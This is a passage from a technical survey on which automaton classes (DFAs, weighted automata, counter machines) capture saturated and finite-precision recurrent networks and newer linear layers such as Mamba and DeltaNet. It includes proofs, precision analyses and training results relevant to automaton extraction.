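where $f_t$ and $u_t$ depend only on the current symbol. The two-state automaton above computes this too, if the crossing has weight $u_t$ and the loop on $q$ has weight $f_t$. Peng and colleagues conjectured that simple RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs are not rational, because their updates put the old state through a nonlinear function.

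The conjecture fails for saturated simple RNNs and GRUs. Such a network has finitely many configurations, so a DFA can track them. The DFA becomes a WFA if each transition gets weight 1 and each state gets a final weight equal to the value the network holds there. As Merrill points out, this WFA can be very large. (The conjecture may still be right for networks with ordinary weights, whose states are not restricted to a few values.) The saturated LSTM, however, is not rational.

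### Why no WFA computes the LSTM's state

The proof in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* uses a count that stops at zero:

$$f_0(x) = \max(\#_a(x) - \#_b(x),\, 0)$$

On strings $a^ib^j$ this is $\max(i - j, 0)$. Part of its Hankel matrix, with prefixes of a's and suffixes of b's, is a triangle:

| | $\epsilon$ | b | bb | bbb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
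| aa | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| aaa | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each row's last nonzero entry is one column further right than that of the row before, so no row is a linear combination of earlier rows. The rank therefore grows without bound as the block gets larger. By the theorem, no WFA computes a function that agrees with $f_0$ on the strings $a^ib^j$.

A saturated LSTM can compute such a function with a single cell. The forget and output gates stay at 1, $h_t = \tanh(c_t)$, and the other two parts are

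$$i_t = \sigma\big(N(10h_{t-1} - 2[b] + 1)\big), \qquad \tilde c_t = \tanh\big(N([a] - [b])\big)$$

Here $[a]$ and $[b]$ again mark the current symbol. The candidate adds one at every a and subtracts one at every b, but the input gate closes when a b arrives and the count is already zero. On aabbb the cell behaves like this:

| Symbol | $h_{t-1}$ | Input to the gate, divided by $N$ | $i_t$ | $c_t$ |
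|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0.76 | 8.6 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 0.96 | 8.6 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.76 | 6.6 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The last b changes nothing. This requires the gate to depend on the count, a property called counter awareness. Reading $h_t$ instead of $c_t$ doesn't restore rationality, because applying tanh to the entries leaves the triangle's zeros in place.

A WFA can still match this cell on short strings, but it needs at least 100 states to match it on all strings up to $a^{100}b^{100}$. The number of states needed grows with the length, much as it does for a DFA that imitates $a^nb^n$.

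WFAs can also compute functions that an LSTM cannot. If the loop on $q$ has weight 2 and the crossing weight is the current binary digit, the two-state automaton computes the value of a binary number. For 101, the three paths score 4, 0 and 1, which sum to 5. These values can double at every step, while the count in an LSTM's cell can grow by at most one per step, even with ordinary finite weights. *A Formal Hierarchy* concludes that none of the simple RNN, GRU, QRNN and LSTM can simulate every WFA. The classes of functions computed by WFAs and LSTMs therefore overlap, but neither contains the other.

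### The QRNN counts without counter awareness

Bradbury, Merity and colleagues (2016), in *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks*, designed the QRNN for speed. An LSTM must finish one step before it can compute the next step's gates, because the gates depend on the previous state. In a QRNN the gates depend only on a window of the last few inputs, so a computer can work out the gates for all positions at once. With a window of two symbols the forget gate and the candidate are

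$$f_t = \sigma(W_f^1 x_{t-1} + W_f^2 x_t), \qquad z_t = \tanh(W_z^1 x_{t-1} + W_z^2 x_t)$$

and only the cell's own update runs step by step. Bradbury and colleagues give three versions of it:

| Version | Update | Output |
|---|---|---|
| f-pooling | $h_t = f_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) \odot z_t$ | $h_t$ |
| fo-pooling | $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) \odot z_t$ | $o_t \odot c_t$ |
| ifo-pooling | $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t$ | $o_t \odot c_t$ |

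The first two have the GRU's tied weights, so their cells stay between −1 and 1 and become finite-state when saturated. Only ifo-pooling has the separate input gate that counting needs. A label such as "QRNN" is therefore too coarse for an extractor. The distinction is easy to miss. *A Formal Hierarchy* proved theorems about ifo-pooling, but its first experiments used fo-pooling, and corrected ones were published later. From here on, QRNN means the ifo version.

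A saturated QRNN is a window-restricted counter machine that can also set a counter to 1 or −1 in one step. Its cells are rational, and so are the counters of any state-restricted machine. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* proves this with two copies of the machine's control. A path starts in the first copy, crosses to the second at some step, and stays there. The weight of the crossing is the amount the machine adds to the counter at that step. Transitions in the second copy have weight 1, except where the machine resets the counter. Those have weight 0, which removes every earlier contribution. The counter's value is the sum of the weights of all paths.

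This construction fails for a counter-aware machine because the next transition would depend on the sum, which no single path contains.

A WFA for a QRNN can be impractically large, though. Peng and colleagues' construction uses on the order of $2|\Sigma|^{K-1}$ states per cell for a window of $K$ symbols, or 35,152 states for 26 letters and a window of four.

### Two strings that no decoder can separate

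The language $a^nb^n\Sigma^*$ contains every string that starts with some a's followed by the same number of b's, whatever comes after them. A saturated LSTM can recognise this language, but a one-layer saturated QRNN can't, however powerful its decoder, because it reaches the same state on one string in the language and one outside it.

For a window of two symbols, these strings will do:

$$w_1 = aaa\,bbb\,aaa\,bbb\,aaa\,bbb$$
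$$w_2 = aaa\,bb\,aaa\,bbbb\,aaa\,bbb$$

The second string comes from the first by moving one b from the first run of b's to the second. Since $w_1$ starts with aaabbb it belongs to the language. In $w_2$ only two b's follow the first three a's, so it does not. But the two strings contain the same pairs of neighbouring symbols, equally often:

| | aa | ab | bb | ba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
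| $w_2$ | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Each pair determines one update, so the QRNN makes the same updates on both strings but in a different order. For a counter that only adds and subtracts, the order doesn't matter. A counter that some pair resets, or sets to ±1, could depend on the order, but both strings end in bbbaaabbb, which contains all four pairs. The last time the counter is reset or set is therefore within this shared ending, and from then on it has the same value on both strings. The same argument works for a wider window with longer runs, and *A Formal Hierarchy* uses runs ten symbols longer than the window.

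The paper attributes this failure to the QRNN's lack of counter awareness, but a state-restricted machine, which isn't counter-aware either, can recognise the language. The machine adds one for each a in the first run and subtracts one for each b in the run that follows. When the next a arrives, it moves to a state in which the counter no longer changes. The decoder accepts if the string began with an a and the frozen count is zero or less. The QRNN fails because it has no lasting memory that the first two runs are over, since this information soon drops out of its window.

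Balanced brackets of a single type do require counter awareness, as a variation on the reshuffling argument shows. If a state-restricted machine reads more blocks than it has control states, where each block is a long run of opening brackets followed by an equally long run of closing brackets, then two blocks start in the same control state. During a long run of closing brackets, the control eventually goes round a loop of some $p$ states. If we move $p$ closing brackets from the later of the two blocks to the earlier one, the control goes round its loop once more in the earlier block and once less in the later one, so overall it makes the same transitions as before. Counters without resets end with the same values, and further blocks at the end bring the others back into agreement. No decoder can therefore tell the two strings apart, even though the original is balanced and the earlier block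 of the new one closes $p$ more brackets than were open.

A simplified counter machine can recognise balanced brackets, because its control can move to a rejecting state when a closing bracket arrives and the count is zero. An LSTM can do the same with an error cell.

A second layer changes what a QRNN can do. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* gives a two-layer QRNN for $a^nb^n\Sigma^*$ (plus the empty string). Its first layer records whether the string began with b and whether ba has occurred, and its second layer counts until the first ba. The second layer's gates can also depend on the first layer's counts. If the first layer counts open brackets, a second-layer cell can record that the count has fallen below zero, so two layers can recognise balanced brackets. Such a network is not rational. On $a^ib^j$ a second-layer cell can hold 1 exactly when $j > i$, and the Hankel matrix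 of that function is triangular again. An extraction method that relies on the QRNN being rational therefore needs a check that the network has only one layer.

### What the decoder adds

To recognise a language, a network needs a decoder as well as a state, and a stronger decoder can make up for a weaker state. For example, no WFA computes the function that is 1 on strings with at least as many b's as a's and 0 on all others, because the function's Hankel matrix contains a triangle. But a QRNN can compute $\#_a - \#_b$, and a decoder with one linear layer then only has to check that the result is not positive.

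For $a^nb^n$, a decoder with one linear layer is not enough. Suppose a QRNN has read $n$ a's, with $n$ larger than its window, and now reads b's. Once the window holds only b's, every further b causes the same update, so each counter either stays constant or changes by a fixed amount, and the decoder's score follows a straight line. To recognise the language, the score would have to be negative after $n - 1$ b's, positive after $n$ and negative again after $n + 1$, which no straight line can do. A two-layer decoder can recognise the language by testing separately whether the count is at most zero and at least zero, and by checking a second cell that counts occurrences of ba.

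An LSTM can use a single linear layer as its decoder because it can do the nonlinear part of the computation in its state. For a string $a^ib^j$, one cell holds $\max(i - j, 0)$ and another holds $\max(j - i, 0)$. Their sum is zero only if $i = j$. A third cell marks strings in which an a follows a b, and the decoder accepts if the three cells add up to zero.

Surprisingly, a WFA can also recognise $a^nb^n$ with a single threshold. *A Formal Hierarchy* uses the function

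$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 - 2(\#_a(x) - \#_b(x))^2 & \text{if } x \in a^*b^* \\ -\tfrac12 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

which is ½ on strings in the language and at most −½ on all others. The square provides the peak that a straight line lacks. It costs little in rank: if the prefix contributes $d$ to the difference and the suffix contributes $e$, then $(d + e)^2 = d^2 + 2de + e^2$, a sum of three products of a prefix term and a suffix term. Prefixes that contain only a's account for a rank of three, prefixes that already contain a b account for another three, and the constant −½ adds one. The total is seven, so a WFA with seven states and a threshold recognises a language that no DFA recognises.

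To benefit from a WFA's ability to count, an extractor has to fit the network's score before the threshold or the values in the state. Suppose it fits the network's decisions instead, coded as 0 and 1. If their Hankel matrix has finite rank $r$, then some $r$ columns determine all the others. Each row has only 0s and 1s in those columns, so there are at most $2^r$ different rows. Two prefixes with the same row give the same decision after every continuation and can share a state, so the language is regular. A WFA can therefore fit the decisions exactly only when a DFA can too.

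At the other extreme, a decoder with unlimited computing power makes the target class nearly meaningless. A WFA can give every string its own number, just as the binary automaton does for numerals, and the decoder can then recover the whole string and do all the computation itself. *A Formal Hierarchy* proves that this combination is Turing-complete. A saturated QRNN can't pass on the whole string because it has too few configurations.

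### Thresholds and comparisons between counters

Merrill defined the threshold counter machine to match the LSTM's gates, which test whether a count $c$ satisfies $c \leq m$ rather than whether it is exactly zero. The proof that it recognises the same languages as the general machine uses division with remainder. To test whether $c \leq 5$, a general machine stores the quotient of $c$ divided by 6 in a counter and the remainder in its control state. A count of 17 becomes quotient 2 and remainder 5, and adding one gives quotient 3 and remainder 0. The control state also tracks the sign of $c$, and a nonnegative $c$ is at most 5 exactly when the quotient is zero.

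The two machines are equally powerful but differ in readability. Replacing one threshold of 5 multiplies the number of control states by at least six, so an extractor that allows thresholds may find a much smaller description of the same network.

Merrill's proof does not cover gates that compare two counters. How well an LSTM can make such comparisons depends on the function $g$ in $h_t = o_t \odot g(c_t)$. Weiss and colleagues note that the comparison works if $g$ is the identity but is unreliable if $g$ is tanh, because tanh maps large counts to nearly the same value. The gate receives 0.76 and 0.96 for counts of 1 and 2, but for counts of 10 and 11 the values differ by about four billionths, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds both to exactly 1. Peephole connections, which feed the cell directly into the gates, avoid the problem.

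In the saturated limit, the gate magnifies even the smallest difference, so the network can still compare two counts after applying tanh. Merrill omits tanh from the saturated LSTM, arguing that a strictly increasing function doesn't change what the network can express. This is clearly right for a test on one cell, but it needs more argument for weighted sums. With counts of 5 and 2, $c_1 - 2c_2$ is 1, but $\tanh(c_1) - 2\tanh(c_2)$ is about −0.93, so the same weights can open a gate in the network without tanh and close it in the network with tanh.

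With finite weights, tanh also makes some thresholds much harder to implement than others. Suppose a gate's input has to rise from −5 to 5 between two neighbouring counts. The network needs a weight of about 13 to separate 0 from 1, but about 127,000 to separate 5 from 6. Tests near zero are therefore far more plausible in a trained LSTM with tanh, and the general machine, with its zero tests, is a sensible first choice of target. Larger thresholds and comparisons between counters are easier to implement in an LSTM that has the identity in place of tanh, or peephole connections.

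The table gives the smallest class that the results above establish for each saturated architecture:

| Saturated architecture | Kind of counting | Smallest automaton class that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN, GRU | none | DFA |
| QRNN with f- or fo-pooling, one layer | none | DFA |
| QRNN with ifo-pooling, one layer | counts, but not counter-aware | window-restricted counter machine that can also set counters to ±1; a WFA for each cell |
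| QRNN with ifo-pooling, two layers | second layer can depend on the first layer's counts | real-time log-space machine; in general no WFA |
| LSTM, each gate test on a single cell | counter-aware | threshold counter machine, equal in power to the general one |
| LSTM, unrestricted gates | counter-aware, can compare counters | real-time log-space machine; in general no WFA |

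## How the class changes with assumptions about precision, and for newer recurrent layers

In the saturated limit, an LSTM's cell can hold any integer, but a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A network with $k$ units of $p$ bits each therefore has at most $2^{pk}$ possible states. In *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, Korsky and Berwick (2019) use this bound to prove that simple RNNs and GRUs are finite-state. As in the saturated case, each possible state of the network becomes a state of a DFA.

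The proof doesn't depend on the architecture, so it also covers the LSTM. A ten-cell LSTM carries twenty numbers from one step to the next, ten in $c_t$ and ten in $h_t$. In 32-bit arithmetic it is a DFA with at most $2^{640}$ states, a number with 193 digits. By this standard every recurrent network belongs to the smallest class, so knowing the architecture doesn't help an extractor choose an automaton. Ordinary computers are also finite-state machines by this standard. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) make the same point about a Turing machine with a bounded tape in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*.

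### Where a 32-bit counter stops

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent every integer up to $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$. Just above that, it can represent only even integers. If a counter is at 16,777,216 and the network adds one, the exact sum is halfway between two representable numbers. Under the usual rounding rule, the result is the one whose last significant binary digit is 0, which is 16,777,216, so the counter stays there however many a's follow. It can still decrease, because 16,777,215 is representable.

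Suppose an LSTM for $a^nb^n$ has exact gates and reads 16,777,221 a's. Its counter stops at 16,777,216, so after 16,777,221 b's the counter is at −5 and the network rejects the string. It would have accepted after 16,777,216 b's. The language it accepts is regular, and the smallest DFA for it has 33,554,434 states, with two for each possible count from 1 to 16,777,216, a start state and a rejecting state.

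The limit depends heavily on the number format. bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training large networks, keeps only 8 significant bits, so a counter stored in it would stop at 256. In 32-bit arithmetic, drift usually makes a trained counter inaccurate long before rounding does.

The counter machine for $a^nb^n$ has three control states and one counter, and it agrees with this LSTM on every string whose count stays within the limit. The DFA agrees with the LSTM on all strings, but an extractor has to find the DFA's 33 million states by queries. If it stops early, it may return the 202-state DFA that matches the counter machine only up to $n = 100$. On $a^{101}b^{101}$ the two disagree, and the counter machine is right. Adding the rule that the count never passes $2^{24}$ makes the counter machine exact. So a counter machine can be the best description of a network even when the network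 is finite-state.

### A stack inside a single number

At the other extreme, Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the early 1990s that a simple recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine if its units have unlimited precision. As Korsky and Berwick describe it, the network has 1,058 units, and its activation function leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises lower numbers to 0 and reduces higher numbers to 1. The network reads the whole input into its state before starting the main computation, which begins after an end marker and runs for as many steps as necessary.

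The memory is in the digits after the binary point. To push a 0 onto a stack of bits, the network replaces a number $g$ by $g/4 + 1/4$. From an empty stack, $g = 0$, repeated pushes give

$$\tfrac14, \quad \tfrac5{16}, \quad \tfrac{21}{64}, \quad \ldots$$

and each push takes up two more binary digits. Weiss and colleagues put the limit at roughly 15 pushes in 32-bit arithmetic. (Starting from zero, the thirteenth push already needs 25 significant digits, so the computer has to round it.) A network that makes one update per symbol in ordinary arithmetic has neither the digits nor the time that the theorem assumes.

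Korsky and Berwick drop the unlimited time but keep the unlimited digits. They build a network with the ReLU activation, $\max(0, x)$, that checks whether brackets of $n$ types balance. It encodes the open brackets in a number $s$, which starts at 0 and changes like this:

$$\text{opening bracket of type } i: \; s \leftarrow \frac{s + 2i}{2n+1} \qquad\quad \text{closing bracket of type } i: \; s \leftarrow (2n+1)\,s - 2i$$

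With two types of bracket, the string ([]) takes $s$ through 2/5, 22/25, 2/5 and back to 0. In base 5 these are 0.2, 0.42, 0.2 and 0, so the digits list the open brackets with the latest one first. Two units together hold $s$, and four more detect and record mismatches. Counters cannot store the order of two types of bracket, so this network can do something that real-time counter machines cannot. In 32-bit arithmetic, though, it can store only about ten open brackets.

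Korsky and Berwick conclude that ReLU networks are at least as powerful as pushdown automata, which are finite-state machines with a stack and recognise the context-free languages. Their argument has a gap. A theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger derives every context-free language from strings of balanced brackets by relabelling, and the relabelling may give two different brackets the same letter. Their network reads the original brackets. For palindromes without a marker in the middle, an opening and a closing bracket both become the letter a, and a network that receives only the letter can't tell whether to push or pop. The construction therefore proves that a ReLU network can run a stack when each input symbol determines the stack operation.

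The GRU requires more assumptions, because its gates and tanh cannot multiply a number by 5. Korsky and Berwick shrink every quantity by a large factor at each step and have the output divide one unit by another, which cancels the shrinking. Their result requires infinite weights and this unusual output function, in addition to unlimited precision.

### Two meanings of "finite precision"

Weiss and colleagues argue that ReLU networks with finite precision can count without bound. One unit counts the steps up, another counts the steps down, and the decoder checks whether the two counts are equal. Korsky and Berwick prove that ReLU networks with finite precision recognise only regular languages. Both are right because they define finite precision differently.

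Korsky and Berwick fix the total number of bits in each unit. Weiss and colleagues argue less formally, but Sarrof and colleagues adopt their notion of precision and define it explicitly. It allows a fixed number of bits after the binary point and an unlimited number before it, so a unit can hold any integer.

| Bits in each unit | Simple RNN with tanh, GRU | ReLU network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
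| fixed in total | DFA | DFA | DFA |
| fixed after the point, unlimited before it | DFA | can count | can count |

The definition makes no difference to simple RNNs and GRUs, because their states lie between −1 and 1 and do not need more bits before the binary point. The second row agrees with the saturated hierarchy wherever the two can be compared. The saturated limit does not exist for ReLU networks in general, because $\max(0, Nx)$ grows without bound as $N$ increases when $x$ is positive.

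Results that agree can rely on very different constructions. To make a GRU imitate a DFA, Korsky and Berwick hold its update gate at exactly ½ and its reset gates at 0.4 and 0.8, values that saturation would push the gates away from. They also assume rounded versions of the sigmoid and tanh for which the equations hold exactly.

If a ReLU network's values can have unlimited bits before the binary point, a unit that reads bits $x_t$ and computes $h_t = 2h_{t-1} + x_t$ can store the whole input as a binary number. After $n$ symbols it can have $2^n$ different values, which for large $n$ is more than the number of configurations any counter machine can reach. Weiss and colleagues' result is therefore a lower bound for ReLU networks, and a counter machine may not be enough to represent the automaton extracted from one.

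An LSTM's cell can't grow like this, since no step can raise its absolute value by more than one. With $p$ bits after the binary point, the cell can take at most $2^{p+1}n + 1$ values after $n$ symbols, so about $p + 1 + \log_2 n$ bits are enough to store it.

This also explains the $O(\log n)$ bits per unit in Merrill's bound on the saturated LSTM. The number of bits follows from saturation, not from an assumed number format, because a saturated cell holds an integer and needs only $\log_2(2n+1)$ bits. The bound does assume that storage grows with the input, from 8 bits for a hundred symbols to 21 for a million. A 32-bit floating-point number can count exactly up to $2^{24}$, so the logarithmic bound describes real hardware fairly well at practical lengths.

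Later papers often assume logarithmic precision instead of deriving it. They allow $c \log n$ bits per number on inputs of length $n$, for some constant $c$, and put no condition on the gates. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, call this a middle ground between fixed and unlimited precision. It provides enough bits to store a count but not a copy of the input.

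### Linear layers and the parity problem

Many newer recurrent layers have no squashing function in their update. Their general form is

$$h_t = A(x_t)\, h_{t-1} + B(x_t)$$

where the matrix $A$ and the vector $B$ depend on the current input but not on the old state. As with the QRNN, an early example, this allows parallel processing. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba have this form, and so do linear RNNs such as DeltaNet and RWKV-7. The theorems about these layers rest on assumptions about precision, not on the saturated limit.

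The update of a single layer that reads symbols directly is equivalent to a weighted finite automaton, so that is the target class. The automaton's transition weights come from $A$, and one extra state, always equal to 1, supplies $B$. If rounding is ignored, a layer with $d$ entries therefore needs at most $d + 1$ automaton states. But real models stack many layers with nonlinear functions between them, and the equivalence then fails for the same reason as in the two-layer QRNN.

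In Mamba, $A$ is diagonal and its entries are never negative. Sarrof and colleagues assume the same kind of finite precision as Weiss and colleagues, and prove that no network built from such layers recognises parity, the language of bit strings with an even number of 1s, at all lengths.

The proof looks at long runs of 1s. During such a run, each entry in the first layer follows $h \leftarrow \alpha h + \beta$ with fixed $\alpha \geq 0$. For example, if $\alpha = ½$ and $\beta = 1$, an entry that starts at 0 goes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 towards 2. Because $\alpha$ is not negative, an entry never reverses direction, so it either converges or grows without limit. After normalisation, the next layer therefore receives a value that converges. A negative gate would avoid this, because with $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 0$, an entry that starts at 1 alternates between −1 and 1.

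If $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the entry holds the exact number of 1s, which determines the parity. But the later layers would have to tell odd from even for counts of any size, and Sarrof and colleagues argue that typical nonlinear functions can't do this after normalisation. The later layers can still check whether a count is zero. Sarrof and colleagues prove that these networks can predict which symbols may come next in $a^nb^n$, $a^nb^nc^n$ and balanced brackets of one type.

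Mamba can count without bound but can't recognise parity, which needs only a two-state DFA. It therefore doesn't fit the nested classes, in which a counter machine can do whatever a DFA can. The regular languages Mamba can recognise are exactly the star-free ones, which regular expressions can describe using complements but no repetition star. Recognising any other regular language involves counting in a cycle, as parity does. An algorithm can decide whether a DFA's language is star-free, so an extractor can test its output for this. If it extracts a DFA for parity from a Mamba network, that DFA can't match the network at every length.

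Alsmann and colleagues reach similar results with a fixed total number of bits. They also call their arithmetic saturated, meaning that numbers too large for the format are capped at the largest available value, which is unrelated to Merrill's limit. With this arithmetic, layers like Mamba's still recognise every star-free language but not $(aa)^*$, the strings made up of an even number of a's. With logarithmic precision, the layers can also count, so they can recognise languages such as $a^nb^nc^n$.

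Sarrof and colleagues also trained Mamba on strings of up to 50 symbols. They counted an answer as correct only if the network predicted the possible next symbols at every position. The three-layer networks had these accuracies:

| Language | Kind | Lengths 1–50 | Lengths 51–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{0,1,2\}^*02^*$ | star-free | 100% | 100% |
| Parity | regular, not star-free | 91% | 17% |
| $(aa)^*$ | regular, not star-free | 4% | 0% |
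| Balanced brackets, one type | counter | 100% | 54% |
| $a^nb^n$ | counter | 100% | 21% |

The results for regular languages match the theorem's prediction. The results for counter languages look worse than their theorem suggests. Sarrof and colleagues attribute this to the construction for counting, which needs values that keep growing, while the construction for star-free languages keeps them bounded. A Mamba network trained on $a^nb^n$ may therefore behave like a counter only at the lengths in its training data, which matters when extracting an automaton from it.

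### Layers that can follow any DFA

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, study a harder task. A text describes swaps among five balls, and the network has to output where each ball ends up. A DFA can do this with 120 states, one for each order of the balls. Assuming logarithmic precision, Merrill et al. prove that threshold circuits of constant depth can simulate both S4 and Mamba. Such circuits can't solve the swapping task unless the complexity classes $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ are equal. Most researchers believe they are different, but the result is still conditional, unlike the one on parity.

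In experiments, a one-layer simple RNN learned a version of the task with the 60 even permutations at every string length tested. S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the strings grew longer.

The remedy is a matrix $A(x_t)$ that isn't diagonal and changes with the input. Let the state vector have a 1 in the place of the DFA's current state and 0 elsewhere, and let each symbol's matrix move the 1 to the next state. For the DFA that tracks whether the number of b's is even, the matrices are

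$$A(a) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A(b) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Merrill and colleagues prove that a single layer of this kind can recognise any regular language, and their implementation learned the permutation task with one layer.

Tracking probabilities is harder than tracking a known state. When an observation rules out some of the states, the remaining probabilities sum to less than 1, and a linear update can't divide by that sum to renormalize them. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) presents this as strong evidence of an inherent difficulty, but also states that with finite precision a DFA could in principle simulate the process.

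Full matrices are expensive, so practical layers restrict them. DeltaNet uses

$$A_t = I - \beta_t\, k_t k_t^\top$$

which changes the state along only one direction, $k_t$. If $k_t$ has length 1, the matrix multiplies that direction by $1 - \beta_t$. For $\beta_t = 2$ and $k_t = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$, it is exactly the swap $A(b)$ above. But if $\beta_t$ stays between 0 and 1, the factor is never negative and parity is out of reach. According to *M²RNN* (2026), positive factors are typical of Mamba and of Gated DeltaNet, a version with extra memory gates. An extractor therefore has to check the permitted range of $\beta_t$, because the name of the layer doesn't settle it.

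Some DFAs need more than one swap per symbol. Counting modulo three, for example, rotates three states, which takes two swaps. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) credits Grazzi and colleagues with showing that products of such matrices can handle any regular language. DeltaProduct, a later design, applies several of these matrices per symbol.

Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* that four layers of DeltaNet or RWKV-7 can compute the function of any weighted finite automaton with rational weights. The first three layers break the automaton's transition matrices into factors of the permitted form, and the fourth multiplies the factors together. The proof uses exact rational numbers whose bit length may grow polynomially with the input, so it allows values that double at every step, which would not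 fit in logarithmic precision.

The paper also describes a task that nonlinear RNNs can solve but linear RNNs apparently cannot. The input lists the edges of a graph in order of their starting nodes, with at most one edge leaving each node, and the network must decide whether a path leads from one given node to another. A counter machine can solve this by storing the number of the node it has reached and updating it when it reads an edge that starts there. The machine is counter-aware because its updates depend on its counts. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues prove that with logarithmic precision, a nonlinear RNN whose update is a small feedforward network can simulate counter machines and solve this task. They also prove that no linear RNN can solve it if a standard conjecture about parallel computation holds.

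They trained networks on graphs with up to 100 nodes and tested them on graphs with up to 300. All architectures did well at the training sizes, but only the nonlinear RNN stayed near perfect on the larger graphs. DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and Mamba got much worse. On a task that multiplies long sequences of 3 × 3 matrices, which a weighted automaton can do, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 did about as well as the nonlinear RNN, but Mamba did not. The theorem only covers what DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can simulate, but together with these results it makes weighted automata a sensible first target for both.

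Linear layers share an older weakness with counter machines. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) points out that their bounded state limits them on tasks that require recalling much of the input. Some models, such as Jamba, therefore alternate recurrent layers with attention, which can access earlier symbols directly. An automaton extracted from the recurrent layers would describe only part of such a model.

The xLSTM, which Beck and colleagues introduced in 2024 as a successor to the LSTM, has linear mLSTM layers and nonlinear sLSTM layers. In the mLSTM layers, the gates depend only on the current input and are never negative, so Sarrof and colleagues' argument about parity should carry over to a network made only of mLSTM layers. In the sLSTM layers, the gates also depend on the previous hidden state, as in the original LSTM, which makes both parity and counter awareness possible. These conclusions are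 based only on the update equations, but they suggest that which automaton to extract from an xLSTM depends on whether it contains any sLSTM layers.

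## Training experiments: do networks learn what the theory allows?

The theorems describe what a network can do with suitable weights. Training has to find such weights from examples, and it may miss a solution that exists or find one that the saturated limit rules out. In 2018 and 2019, researchers ran three sets of experiments with small networks on counting languages. The LSTM learned to count in all three, as the theory predicts. The results for the GRU and the simple RNN conflict, which matters when ruling out counting from the architecture alone.

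### Learning to accept or reject

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with one layer of ten units as acceptors, which read a whole string and then answer yes or no. The training strings went up to $n = 100$ for $a^nb^n$ and up to $n = 50$ for $a^nb^nc^n$. Afterwards they looked for the lengths at which each network first went wrong:

| Language | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | correct up to $n = 256$, then rejects $a^nb^n$ and accepts $a^nb^{n+1}$ | accepts $a^nb^{n+1}$ from $n = 39$ and $a^nb^{n+2}$ from $n = 98$; rejects $a^nb^n$ from $n = 199$ |
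| $a^nb^nc^n$ | correct up to $n = 100$, then also accepts $a^nb^{n+1}c^n$; rejects $a^nb^nc^n$ from $n = 121$ | already accepts $a^9b^{10}c^{12}$; rejects $a^nb^nc^n$ from $n = 64$ |

The LSTM stays correct to at least twice the largest $n$ in its training data, then fails because of drift. The GRU fails well within its training range. The negative examples help explain how training could leave this error uncorrected. Weiss and colleagues made them by drawing the number of a's and the number of b's independently. Among unequal pairs of numbers from 1 to 100, only one in a hundred has exactly one b too many, so training barely penalizes a network that is off by one. But the LSTM learned from the same kind of examples, so the difference between the two architectures still needs explaining.

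Plots of the networks' memories suggest an explanation. On $a^{1000}b^{1000}$, some entries of the LSTM's cell clearly count, even though the network misclassifies this string. On $a^{100}b^{100}c^{100}$, two entries count, as in the standard machine with two counters. In the GRU for $a^nb^n$, some entries may count within a limited range, but they become erratic around the 1,750th symbol, long after the network has started to misclassify. The GRU for $a^nb^nc^n$ is even harder to interpret.

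Weiss and colleagues also tested each network on 1,000 random strings that were correct or nearly correct. For $a^nb^n$ these had the form $a^{n+i}b^{n+j}$, with $n$ up to 200 and with $i$ and $j$ between −2 and 2. For $a^nb^nc^n$ they had a third offset, and $n$ went up to 150. The last column below, which isn't from the paper, gives the score of a machine that rejects everything, assuming that each offset is equally likely to be any of the five whole numbers.

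| Language | LSTM | GRU | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 100% | 87.0% | about 80% |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 98.6% | 86.9% | about 96% |

On $a^nb^nc^n$ the GRU did worse than a machine that does nothing, so 86.9% sounds much better than it is.

These results cover only two architectures, and the paper mentions no repeated runs. Merrill and, more recently, *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (2025) describe the experiment as also testing simple RNNs, but Weiss and colleagues do not report training any.

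### Learning to predict the next symbol

Merrill trained language models, which predict each symbol from the symbols before it, and got a very different result. The strings had the form $a^nb^nc$, with $n$ from 5 to 1,000 in training and from 2,000 to 2,200 in the test. Each network had only two hidden units. In a second experiment, Merrill added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the state at every step. For the LSTM, the noise went into the cell.

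| Architecture | All symbols | Final c | All symbols, with noise | Final c, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 100.0% | 100.0% | 49.9% | 100.0% |
| GRU | 99.9% | 100.0% | 53.9% | 100.0% |
| LSTM | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The overall score and the score on c each mean little without the other. On a test string with $n = 2{,}100$, which has 4,201 symbols, a network that always predicts a repeat of the last symbol is wrong only at the first b and at the c. It therefore scores 99.95% overall without counting anything, but zero on c. A network that predicts c after every b gets every c right, but it is wrong about every b and scores about 50% overall. The simple RNN with noise has these scores, so it has probably learned this rule. The GRU with noise does slightly better, perhaps because it predicts b for a while before it switches to c.

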